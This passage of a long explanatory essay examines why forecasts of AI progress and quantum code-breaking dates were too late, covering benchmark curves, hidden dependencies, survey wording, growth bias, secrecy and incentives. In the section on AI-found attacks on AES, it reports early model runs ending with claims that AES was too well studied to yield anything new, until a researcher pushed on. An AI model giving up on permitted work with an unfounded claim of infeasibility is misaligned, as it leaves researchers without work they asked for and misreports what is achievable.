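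The forecast greatly underestimated the growth in effective compute from 2020 to 2025. Alexander thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, but nobody can score that part of the forecast yet.

### Misses while progress was steady

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* gives the popular version of the compounding argument, pointing out that something that doubles twice a year grows a millionfold in a decade. But a forecaster who knows the doubling time already expects that growth, so compounding makes forecasts too late only when people leave out a factor, underestimate one or fail to do the multiplication.

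One way to test this is to see whether AI forecasts went wrong even when progress kept to its trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method, which estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and relates them to scores by

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is larger for benchmarks whose tasks are all about equally hard. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

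The method uses no information about dates, yet the best models' ability rises in a nearly straight line over time. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026, it rose by about 16 points a year.

The index has sped up once. Since April 2024 it has risen nearly twice as fast as before, and Epoch AI (2026) links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone who projected the old rate in 2023 left out these models, which barely existed yet. This may help explain why forecasters were so far off on the olympiad medal, but it can't explain the MATH result of 2022, which came two years before the acceleration.

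It also can't explain the more recent misses. Forecasts were too low on Cybench for 2025, on LiveCodeBench Pro a few months later, and probably on METR's time horizons in spring 2026. All of these came after the bend, when the index was rising at about the same rate each year and showed no new source of progress.

The shape of the score curve is a better candidate. Suppose that a benchmark has an α of 4 and that ability rises by 0.55 a year, the rate that Ho, Denain and colleagues found on their original scale. A model that scores 5% has successors that score as follows:

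| Year | Score | Forecast from adding the previous year's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 1 | 32% | 9% |
| 2 | 81% | 59% |
| 3 | 98% | 100% (the maximum) |

Ability rises by the same amount every year. A forecaster who extends the trend in scores predicts far too low at first and slightly too high at the end. Ho, Denain and colleagues add that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet. People who see a row of scores near zero may also overestimate how difficult a benchmark is.

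Benchmark forecasts fit this explanation only loosely. The three forecasts that were too high were for benchmarks where scores ended between 66% and 81%, and the largest error was on MATH, where scores started at 7%. But scores on MMLU and OSWorld ended in or above that same range, and those forecasts were too low.

Time horizons curve upward for a similar reason. In the data of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises with the model's ability, so a steady ability gain of 0.55 a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year, doubling it roughly every four months. They extended this trend to project a 50% horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. If the horizon turns out much longer than that, progress will have sped up beyond the trend.

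A single index can still hide uneven progress. Anthropic's models did better on software problems than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. A forecaster who predicted the general trend exactly could therefore underestimate progress in programming, where several of the recent misses occurred.

### When the factors stop growing

The same arithmetic makes forecasts too early when a factor stops growing or the gap is larger than expected. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, predicted human-level AI for 2010, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. He too was extrapolating the growth of computing power.

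In AI, spending is the source of growth most likely to run out. On Cotra's assumption about prices, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. For raw compute to grow 3.6 times a year, larger budgets or longer training runs have to supply the remaining factor of 2.7. If budgets supply all of it, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $390 billion in six years, more than the cap in Cotra's model, which is 1% of the American economy.

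The effect on a forecast depends on what happens to the other factors. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, a remaining gap of 1,000 times closes in 2.9 years. If spending stops growing but prices and algorithms keep improving at their recent rates, it takes 5 years. If algorithmic progress also drops to the 1.3 times a year that Cotra assumed, it takes nearly 13. Gundlach and colleagues' findings make that last case more likely than it would be if the factors were independent. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that compute growth would start slowing in about four years, around the time when, on its extrapolation, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time.

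Algorithms don't improve steadily for every problem either. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 families of algorithms, in which between 30% and 43% improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size. Many others hardly improved. Forecasters who assume algorithmic gains on other problems because AI and factoring have had them will predict some advances too early.

A quantum computer can't have fewer physical qubits than logical ones, which limits how far the estimates can fall. The October 2026 design for cat qubits already needs only about 16 physical qubits for each logical one, so better error correction could reduce the number of physical qubits at most 16-fold. At 1.65 times a year, that would take about five and a half years. Any further saving would have to come from an algorithm that needs fewer logical qubits, and Babbush and colleagues, whose work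 has helped to bring the estimates down, write that the estimates "cannot drop indefinitely".

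## Do hidden dependencies explain the early arrivals?

Hidden dependencies explain why forecast errors occur together, but not why so many recent forecasts of AI progress were too low. A hidden dependency is a link between steps or fields that a forecast treats as separate. For example, the formula for compounding gains assumes that hardware and methods improve independently, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some better methods bring larger gains on larger AI models. Missing a link like this can make a forecast date too late or too early.

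### Five steps and a common cause

Suppose a technology needs five things to go right by 2030, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose that all five steps also depend on one shared factor, such as a general method with a 50% chance of working. If it works, each step is 90% likely, and if it fails, each step is 10% likely. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, the average of 90% and 10%. But the chance of all five is now about 30%, which is half of 0.9⁵ plus a negligible half of 0.1⁵.

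| Steps that happen | Chance if independent | Chance with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 30% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 31% | 4% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |

A forecaster who multiplied the five probabilities would underestimate the chance that all five steps happen by a factor of nine, even if each probability were correct. However, the dependence between the steps also raises the chance that none of them happens from 3% to 30%, and the average number that happen is still two and a half.

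Treating linked steps as independent can make a forecast too late or too early. If the technology needs all five steps, the mistake makes success look too unlikely and the date too late. If any one of five routes would be enough, it makes the date too early, because the chance that at least one succeeds appears to be 97% when it is really 70%. Quantum computing has several rival kinds of hardware, including superconducting chips, single atoms and cat qubits, but their chances of success are linked because they all need error correction. A problem with error correction could stop all of them.

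### The error-correction threshold

Error correction is also the clearest case of a single obstacle holding back many steps. The simplest code stores a bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability p, the vote fails when at least two copies flip, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. The extra copies help when p is 10%, since the vote fails only 2.8% of the time, but they do harm when p is 60%, since it fails 65% of the time. The threshold is the error rate at which extra copies stop helping, which is 50% here.

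For the surface code the threshold is much lower, around 1% per operation, because the operations that look for errors also introduce some. A common rule of thumb puts the chance that a logical qubit fails in one round of checks at about

0.1 × (p / 1%)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and d is the width of the patch. A patch takes about 2(d + 1)² physical qubits, and the table shows three sizes.

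| Physical error rate | 32 qubits (d = 3) | 288 qubits (d = 11) | 1,352 qubits (d = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.16% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion |

Adding more than a thousand physical qubits to a logical qubit makes it 100 billion times more reliable if the physical error rate is 0.1%, but no more reliable if the rate is 1%. Above 1%, adding qubits makes the logical qubit less reliable.

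Every large quantum calculation needs reliable logical qubits, so the error-correction threshold held back simulating molecules as much as breaking RSA. Once hardware passes that threshold, all such calculations become possible in principle, and a forecaster who had given each a separate date should bring them all forward together. According to Aaronson, several kinds of hardware had reached or passed the threshold by the end of 2025.

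But physicists have known about the threshold since the 1990s, so it is no reason to think that the experts overlooked something.

The rule of thumb also assumes that errors are independent. The exponent (d + 1)/2 is the number of separate errors that must combine to make a patch fail. If a burst of errors, perhaps from a cosmic ray, ruined a whole patch once in a million rounds, the 1,352-qubit patch would fail about that often instead of once in 100 trillion rounds, and a larger patch would do no better. Google's researchers found bursts of this kind and greatly reduced them. Aaronson writes that experiments with up to hundreds of qubits and thousands of operations have revealed only kinds of noise that engineers know how to handle, though he leaves open the possibility of surprises at larger sizes. Such a surprise would delay every application at once.

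### Machine learning and error correction

Progress can also come from a field that the forecaster wasn't watching. Decoding a quantum computer's error checks is the kind of pattern recognition that neural networks do well. In 2024 Google's researchers published AlphaQubit, a neural network that decodes the surface code. Trained on simulated errors and then on data from Google's Sycamore chip, it made about 30% fewer errors than a leading fast decoder and about 6% fewer than a more accurate but very slow one. The 2024 version was also too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip, which runs a round of checks every microsecond.

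The gain is small by the rule of thumb. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, widening a patch by two qubits cuts logical errors tenfold, so a one-off 30% cut in those errors equals about a sixth of that step. It would save about 2.5% of the qubits in the 1,352-qubit patch. Nearer the threshold, at 0.5%, the same cut equals half a step. Machine learning could matter more for the high-rate codes in the 2026 designs, where decoding is slow, because a fast and accurate decoder would remove an obstacle that several designs share.

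### AI systems that find attacks on encryption

Forecasts of when encryption will fail are mostly about quantum hardware. AI has added another route, which is finding weaknesses in the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview.

One is on HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature method that had survived two years of expert review. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. This took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person supervising it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK now takes about 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, or 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody uses HAWK yet.

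The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher for data in transit and storage, weakened to seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still completely impractical. Early runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied for anyone to find anything new. These were in effect forecasts, and they proved wrong when the model found the attack after a researcher told it several times to keep looking for original ideas.

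### The November 2026 result

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It had obtained the results with unreleased Claude models. The security of two American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography, ML-KEM (for agreeing on a secret key) and ML-DSA (for signatures), depends on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. Both standards use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes them more efficient.

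The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as about

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the size of each structured block, k is the lattice's rank (the number of blocks along a side), and poly(k) is an expression that grows like a power of k. To see how slowly this grows with n, set poly(k) to 1. A block size of 256 then takes 2⁶⁴ steps and a block size of 512 takes 2⁸¹, about 130,000 times more. With an exponential attack, doubling n would square the cost.

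The exponent is actually much larger. CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimates that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (a 302-digit number) quantum operations would be far too few to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by increasing k, and the number of operations the attack needs still rises steeply with k.

Anthropic's own statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces, sets out these limits:

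- The method beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and at real sizes it is dramatically slower.
- It needs a quantum computer.
- Anthropic tested whether it could extend the method into a practical threat, and found that it could not.
- The company still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key methods available, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.
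- The other three papers increase its confidence in unstructured lattices, which have no such pattern to exploit.

CIRG largely agrees but is less certain about what comes next. It expects improvements to the attack in the near future, and says a key question is whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, went further before the paper appeared, writing that we could no longer assume these structured problems are hard for quantum computers. After seeing the paper, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can slow the growth in computation as k increases, according to a passage quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. A Slovak-language report from Root.cz, *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, notes that Anthropic also published versions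 of the main claims in Lean, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes a reviewer who called the result a surprise "as a theoretical matter". The result could be counted as an early arrival only against a forecast date, and no published forecast of it is available. It does not affect RSA or elliptic curves, so it does not bring Q-Day closer, but it does raise the possibility that their replacements are weaker than expected.

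Other dependencies of this kind may still be hidden. In a footnote, CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, and few people forecasting the life of an encryption standard would have thought to follow it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* attributes the National Security Agency's advice of December 2026 to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the November papers. If he is right, forecasters outside the companies can't yet account for those findings.

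The same link can help defenders. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote in July that AI had become good at this work at almost the best possible time, because the world is still choosing its new encryption. Weak candidates such as HAWK can fail before anyone depends on them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI progress can also speed itself up if AI systems do part of the work of building better ones. The strongest evidence so far is METR's study of Anthropic. From it, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

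Much depends on the parts of the work that AI does not speed up. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the tasks follow one another, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the whole 3.6 times faster, and even if that 80% took no time at all, the whole would be only five times faster. By the same formula, a 1.7-fold gain means that AI has sped up work that used to take at least 41% of the time.

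Checking was the slow part of the attack on AES. The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If the model had found it instantly, the project would still have taken about four-fifths as long. Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck for academic cryptography. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. Proofs in Lean may make checking easier in mathematics, but testing a new training method requires training a model, which takes computing time.

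Whether the feedback speeds up or dies out depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the first of five generations of AI systems takes a year to develop. At a constant pace, all five take 60 months. If each generation helps develop the next, so that each takes four-fifths as long as the one before, they take 40. If the help is too small to make up for harder problems, and each generation takes a tenth longer than the last, they take 73. Overlooking the feedback therefore makes the forecast too late when development speeds up. When it slows down, overlooking the help makes little difference, but overlooking the growing difficulty makes the forecast too early.

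The steady rise of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and Naam's figures on real tasks at OpenAI and Google are the evidence against a speedup. Neither contradicts METR's finding, which covers a single company and includes models it hadn't released. Membrey (2026) claims in *AI and encryption* that progress that might once have taken 50 years could now take five, but gives no evidence for this tenfold speedup. He is an executive at ExpressVPN, which builds quantum-resistant encryption into its product.

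Feedback explains very little of the record so far. AI did almost none of the research behind the 2022 MATH result, the largest forecasting miss among the test scores. The people who now forecast human-level AI also know about this feedback, so it isn't a hidden dependency. The AI Futures Project, for example, includes it in its model.

### Links that hold a technology back

Forecasters also leave out things that a technology needs, and these omissions can delay its arrival but never bring it forward. A plan with five independent steps, each 90% likely to be finished by a certain year, has a 59% chance of being complete by then. If the plan needs five more such steps that nobody listed, the chance falls to 35%.

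Resource estimates for quantum computers can miss hidden dependencies because they count qubits and hours. A machine with a million superconducting qubits also needs wiring, control electronics, very cold refrigerators and a decoder that can keep up. Driverless cars had a similar problem, since software that could drive in one suburb was only part of what a service in many cities required.

Supply limits can delay several projects at once. The polysilicon shortage that raised solar prices in 2021 affected manufacturers who were otherwise unconnected. The refrigerators that cool superconducting qubits use helium-3, a scarce gas, so a shortage would delay every company that relies on them.

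Adoption takes time even after a technology works. Replacing encryption can take years, partly because many applications and devices have their own built-in encryption, so organisations have to update each one separately, as the security company QuSecure explains in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

The November result could slow this work if it makes people hesitate. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations already using the new standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys or methods in a hurry risks mistakes that would expose data. CIRG recommends continuing the migration, but it also wants NIST to prioritise further standards based on different mathematics, even if they are somewhat less efficient. HAWK would need keys twice as long to recover its strength, which removes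 much of its appeal, so rapid progress in finding attacks may delay a new signature standard.

The longest delay of this kind is between Shor's algorithm and a machine to run it on. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) points out that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor showed how to break it. He is sceptical that anyone will build the machine, and thinks the quantum computers that start-ups now offer are useless. The experiments of 2025 don't justify that much scepticism, but he is right about the delay. In 1994 most of the work still lay in the hardware, though the algorithm may have looked like the hard part.

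### Larger errors in both directions

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in batches, in both directions. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated its progress, and the pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s overestimated it. The pioneers' errors probably also had a common cause, since the computers of the time were far too slow for the methods that eventually worked.

Hidden dependencies would produce mainly early arrivals if forecasters usually reached their dates by multiplying the probabilities of several required steps. Few of the forecasts that AI has beaten were made this way. Steinhardt's contestants and the participants in the 2022 tournament predicted each test score directly. Cotra built her forecast from separate parts, but her largest error was in the growth rate of one part, and connecting the parts better would not have corrected it.

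If missed dependencies were the only cause, forecasts would have large errors in both directions, as Fye and colleagues and Mullins found for technology in general. AI forecasts since 2021 have mostly been too late. The improvement of language models is a shared cause that can explain many of these errors, but it doesn't explain why so few forecasters gave that improvement enough weight beforehand.

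## Are the forecasters, or the questions put to them, at fault?

Researchers have found several faults in forecasters and in the surveys they answer. Most of these faults can make a forecast too early as easily as too late, so they can't explain why AI forecasts since 2021 have mostly been too late. The exception is a tendency to underestimate exponential growth (growth by the same percentage in every period). But most of the evidence for this tendency comes from people answering by intuition, so it may not apply to professional forecasters, who can use a calculator.

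### Intuition about exponential growth

In a classic 1975 experiment, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose by a factor of e, about 2.7, every year, and asked for its value in the tenth year. Continuing the series gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Ninety percent of the people gave less than half of that.

A simple formula described the answers. If a quantity grows as e^(bx), where x is the number of years, people continued it as if it grew as

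αe^(βbx)

Here α was about 1, so people got the starting level roughly right. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, β was typically below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 who sees a quantity double every year expects it to rise by about 15% a year. After ten years the quantity has grown 1,024-fold, but that person expected fourfold growth. Showing people more of the series did not help, as the paper's title indicates.

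Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, put a similar question to 227 students at Swiss universities in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, excluding those who studied subjects such as mathematics and physics. The students had to estimate, without a calculator, how many infections a country with 974 would have in 30 days. Half were told the daily growth rate and half the equivalent doubling time.

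| What the students were told | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% growth a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% growth a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |

Adding 26% of the original 974 every day, without compounding, gives about 8,600. The median answer of 15,000 is much closer to that than to a million. The students also knew about the bias. In both groups, more than 80% thought most of the others had underestimated the answer to the faster-growth question.

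Schonger and Sele then asked how many infections the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% a day to 9%. The answer is about 985,000, nearly all the infections that would occur at the faster rate. Most students guessed far too low, even compared with what their other answers implied. People who make this mistake will underrate any change in a growth rate, whether growth speeds up or slows down. They could miss both the acceleration in AI progress in 2024 and the delay that a fall in spending would cause.

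The bias also affects how people see the recent past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated growth by 45.7% on average.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people misjudge exponential series much less when the series falls than when it rises. The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 is falling, so this bias should distort views of it less than views of rising quantities such as AI time horizons.

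### Whether experts share the bias

According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, earlier studies have found the bias even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. But forecasters can calculate growth rather than rely on intuition. Cotra's 2020 model compounded growth correctly, and its main error was the growth rate she chose.

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 question about METR's time horizons allows a rough check. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months from 1.5 hours, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Someone with a β of 0.2 would forecast 2 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which implies doubling about every seven months. By this measure the experts allowed for a little over half of the growth rate, far more than the people in the 1975 experiment.

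The panel may not have made an arithmetical mistake, though. Some probably expected progress to slow, and others may have assumed a longer doubling time. Kokotajlo had been using a doubling time of five and a half months until that April, which gives 4.3 hours. The panel's answers don't show whether people chose too low a rate or failed to work out what their rate implied.

A stronger reason for doubt is that participants in the 2022 tournament greatly overestimated how fast carbon capture would grow, a mistake that people who can't imagine rapid growth wouldn't make. The bias also doesn't apply directly to the largest forecasting error on an AI test, the 2022 MATH result, because a score out of 100% can't grow exponentially for long. It fits the forecasts of AI companies' revenue better.

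### Asking for a year or for a probability

A survey about when something will happen can name a probability and ask for the year, as in "When will there be a 50% chance?", or name a year and ask for the probability. Both questions are about the same curve of probability over time, so a consistent person's answers should agree.

AI researchers' answers depend on how the question is asked. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents either to name a year or to give probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, because AI Impacts doesn't know which version of the question is more accurate.

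*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey in the series, found the same effect in all the prediction questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that in a separate 2019 survey, asking for a year gave timelines 57% shorter than asking for a probability.

The Global Risk Institute's survey on Q-Day asks quantum experts only for probabilities. If they respond to wording as AI researchers do, asking them for a year instead would produce earlier dates. The survey always asks its question the same way, so its results can't show whether they do.

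This effect can move a date by 17 years, but it can't explain why the dates have moved earlier since 2022, because AI Impacts used both versions of the question each time. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

### Tasks, occupations and averages

An even larger gap, 56 years in the latest survey, separates the answers to AI Impacts' questions about automating every task and automating every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers some possible causes. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people estimate dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular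 jobs may make full automation seem further away. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked not to.

Answers to broad questions also shift more than answers to narrow ones. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier (12 by the figure first published for 2022). The dates for the 32 narrower milestones moved one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. If visible progress alone had changed researchers' forecasts, the narrow dates should have moved a good deal too, so the broad date probably reflects the general mood as well as the evidence.

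The same people can also change their forecasts by many years. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares the answers that 49 researchers gave to the same version of the question in 2016 and 2019. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076.

Turning hundreds of answers into one date adds another source of variation. Each person gives three points on a curve, and the analyst fits a full curve to each person's points and then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose three people put the chance of some event by 2040 at 80%, 50% and 2%. The middle person's median date is 2040, but the average of the three probabilities is 44%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later. AI Impacts averages the curves.

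### Wide answer ranges and small panels

Experts in the Q-Day survey choose probability ranges, so the pessimistic and optimistic ten-year estimates for 2025 are 21 percentage points apart. The gap is larger than that year's rise in the optimistic estimate. Mosca and Piani's published counts show that seven of the 26 experts chose the range from 30% to 70%, and their answers account for about 11 of the 21 points. Asking each expert for a single number would remove the gap.

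There were so few experts, and their answers were so spread out, that chance alone would typically have moved the average by nine or ten points if the 2024 and 2025 panels had been separate random samples. Some people answered both times, which reduces the noise, but the nine-point rise that the later end date doesn't explain could still come from who happened to reply.

Who replies also matters in large surveys. In the 2023 AI survey, respondents who earned their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest. Only three of the 26 quantum experts were from Asia.

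### Information that arrives after the survey

Surveys take time to publish, and the answers in AI Impacts' latest survey were more than 18 months old when they came out, as Portfolio notes. The 2025 survey of quantum experts closed just before the early 2026 papers came out, so Gidney's design was among the newest work the experts cited.

The forecasters would not have known about the Pinnacle design, which came out a few weeks too late for them and needs a tenth as many qubits as Gidney's. If the number of qubits on the best machine doubles every year, that reduction brings the date forward by a little over three years, provided that somebody can build the links between distant qubits that the design requires.

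More frequent surveys help less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month, yet its time-horizon forecast was probably still too low. People may also fail to react to published news. In 2022, AI researchers did not react to Google's PaLM paper, although it had already moved the Metaculus date.

Forecasters with old information also don't have to predict too late a date, because they can allow for further falls in resource estimates before anyone publishes them.

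### Results that researchers keep to themselves

In February 1939 the physicists Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner published their explanation of nuclear fission. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and shared the answer only through military channels. Aaronson compares this to quantum computing in a December 2025 post. He expects the people who estimate how many qubits it takes to break real encryption to stop publishing at some point, to avoid helping adversaries, and writes that they may already have stopped.

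One reader of his blog doubted that such secrecy would achieve much, because anyone able to build a large quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm on small numbers and work out from the results how many qubits a real key would need. But forecasters also use the estimates. If the published figures stop falling while the secret ones continue to fall, forecasters may mistake this for a lack of progress.

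A few months later, Babbush and colleagues at Google published the size of their elliptic-curve circuits but withheld the circuits. They backed this figure with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a statement without learning anything else. The proof covers a test of the hidden circuits on inputs the team couldn't choose. The team argues that the details could now help attackers, but that defenders still need estimates they can trust to judge how near the danger is. They also worry that unsupported estimates could damage public confidence in cryptocurrencies, whose value depends on it.

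Google published its number but withheld the method, whereas Frisch and Peierls kept the number itself secret. This difference matters a lot to forecasters, who need the number. But other researchers can't improve circuits they haven't seen, so the next public reduction may come later.

Mosca and Piani asked the quantum experts how much secret work by governments, companies or criminals could change the timeline. Of the 22 who answered, most thought it could shift the date by two years or more, and 27% thought it could do so by more than three. These are guesses about work the experts presumably can't see, but the shift is about as large as the change in the survey's own dates since 2021.

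Secrecy can hide failures as well as successes. A company that finds a new source of errors in its quantum chips has little reason to announce it, and outsiders who see only the successes will expect a quantum computer too soon. Something similar may happen in AI, since the bottleneck analysis that Anthropic removed from METR's study could have contained reasons to expect slower progress.

### Careers, money and the dates people give

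An academic who predicts too much too soon may lose the respect of colleagues, while a company raising money benefits from predicting an early date. If these pressures affect forecasts, we would expect academics' dates to be too late and companies' dates to be too early.

Companies' dates tend to be too early. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's early-2025 forecast that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Ford, General Motors and Rigetti all missed dates they had announced for their own products. In quantum computing, Aaronson sees almost no overlap between companies trying to solve the technical problems and those that have optimised for stock-market listings.

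An early forecast may still be sincere. People at AI companies see unreleased models, which gives them a reason other than money to expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. Different incentives would produce that split, but so would different information, and the interviews can't separate the two explanations. Amodei's later call for a slowdown also fits poorly with a simple wish to sell, though warning that a product is powerful can attract investors too.

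Evidence that academics hold back early forecasts is thin and mostly indirect. The best comes from a survey on a related subject, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which asked 67 experts how likely it is that computers capable of subjective experience will exist by 2040, and what others in their own group would say. The specialists in AI research and policy guessed, on average, that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50% (p = 0.01 for the difference). Such a gap would arise if people who expect early dates kept quiet, because their colleagues would underestimate how many of them there are.

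Caviola and Saad mention that explanation and others. The specialists may have thought they knew something their colleagues didn't, or the survey may have attracted people who expect such machines early. The seven professional forecasters made the opposite mistake, guessing 30% when their median was 15%. The survey asked for private opinions, so it can't show that anyone published a later date than they believed.

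Other signs of professional pressure are anecdotal, such as Gambhir's remark that energy experts risk ridicule. Babbush and colleagues write that quantum researchers gain prestige by improving code-breaking algorithms, but that discussing the consequences is often taboo in the field. That taboo may discourage people from naming dates, but it doesn't explain why the dates they do name would be too late.

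The contests are the strongest evidence against the idea that pressure on academics explains the errors. Hypermind paid its forecasters for accuracy, and they still made the largest miss, on MATH. The superforecasters had no position in AI research to protect, and they did worse on AI than the experts.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That would deal with the companies' incentives, but academics working at an independent institution might still have incentives of their own.

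### Which fault makes forecasts only too late

Only the growth bias would consistently produce errors in one direction, and only for quantities that keep growing exponentially. A change in wording, a small panel or a missing paper can move a forecast date either way. Incentives push different groups in opposite directions, so their effect on the average forecast depends on who answers. A survey made up mostly of academics could therefore give dates that are too late, though nobody has shown that one does.

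If the growth bias is at work, people should also miss by more when growth is faster. In the Swiss experiment, the median answer from students who saw percentages was 2.6 times too low at 9% a day and 67 times too low at 26%. Time horizons and AI revenue both grow fast, and forecasts for both have been too low. But the bias should be weaker for falling series such as solar costs, and experts still underestimated how far those would fall. Computing power was also growing exponentially in the 1950s and 1960s, yet the pioneers of AI gave dates that were decades too early.

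A survey could test for the bias by asking the same people for a growth rate and for the value they expect at the end of the period. If the final value is lower than their rate implies, they have underestimated the compounding. If the two agree but the forecast is still too low, the mistake was in the rate.

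## What should a forecaster change after a run of early arrivals?

After a run of early arrivals, a forecaster should work out how many separate mistakes the run contains and correct the assumption that failed. Moving every forecast by the same amount helps a little on average but makes many of them worse. Some decisions don't need a better date, because a small chance of an early arrival is enough to settle them.

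### Why nobody can plan to raise a probability

Forecasters are inconsistent if they expect their probability of a fixed event, such as a code-breaking quantum computer by 2040, to be higher next year on average. Whatever makes them expect this, such as having raised the probability five times in a row, is already a reason to raise it today.

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this rule from the basic laws of probability. For an event H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

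P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

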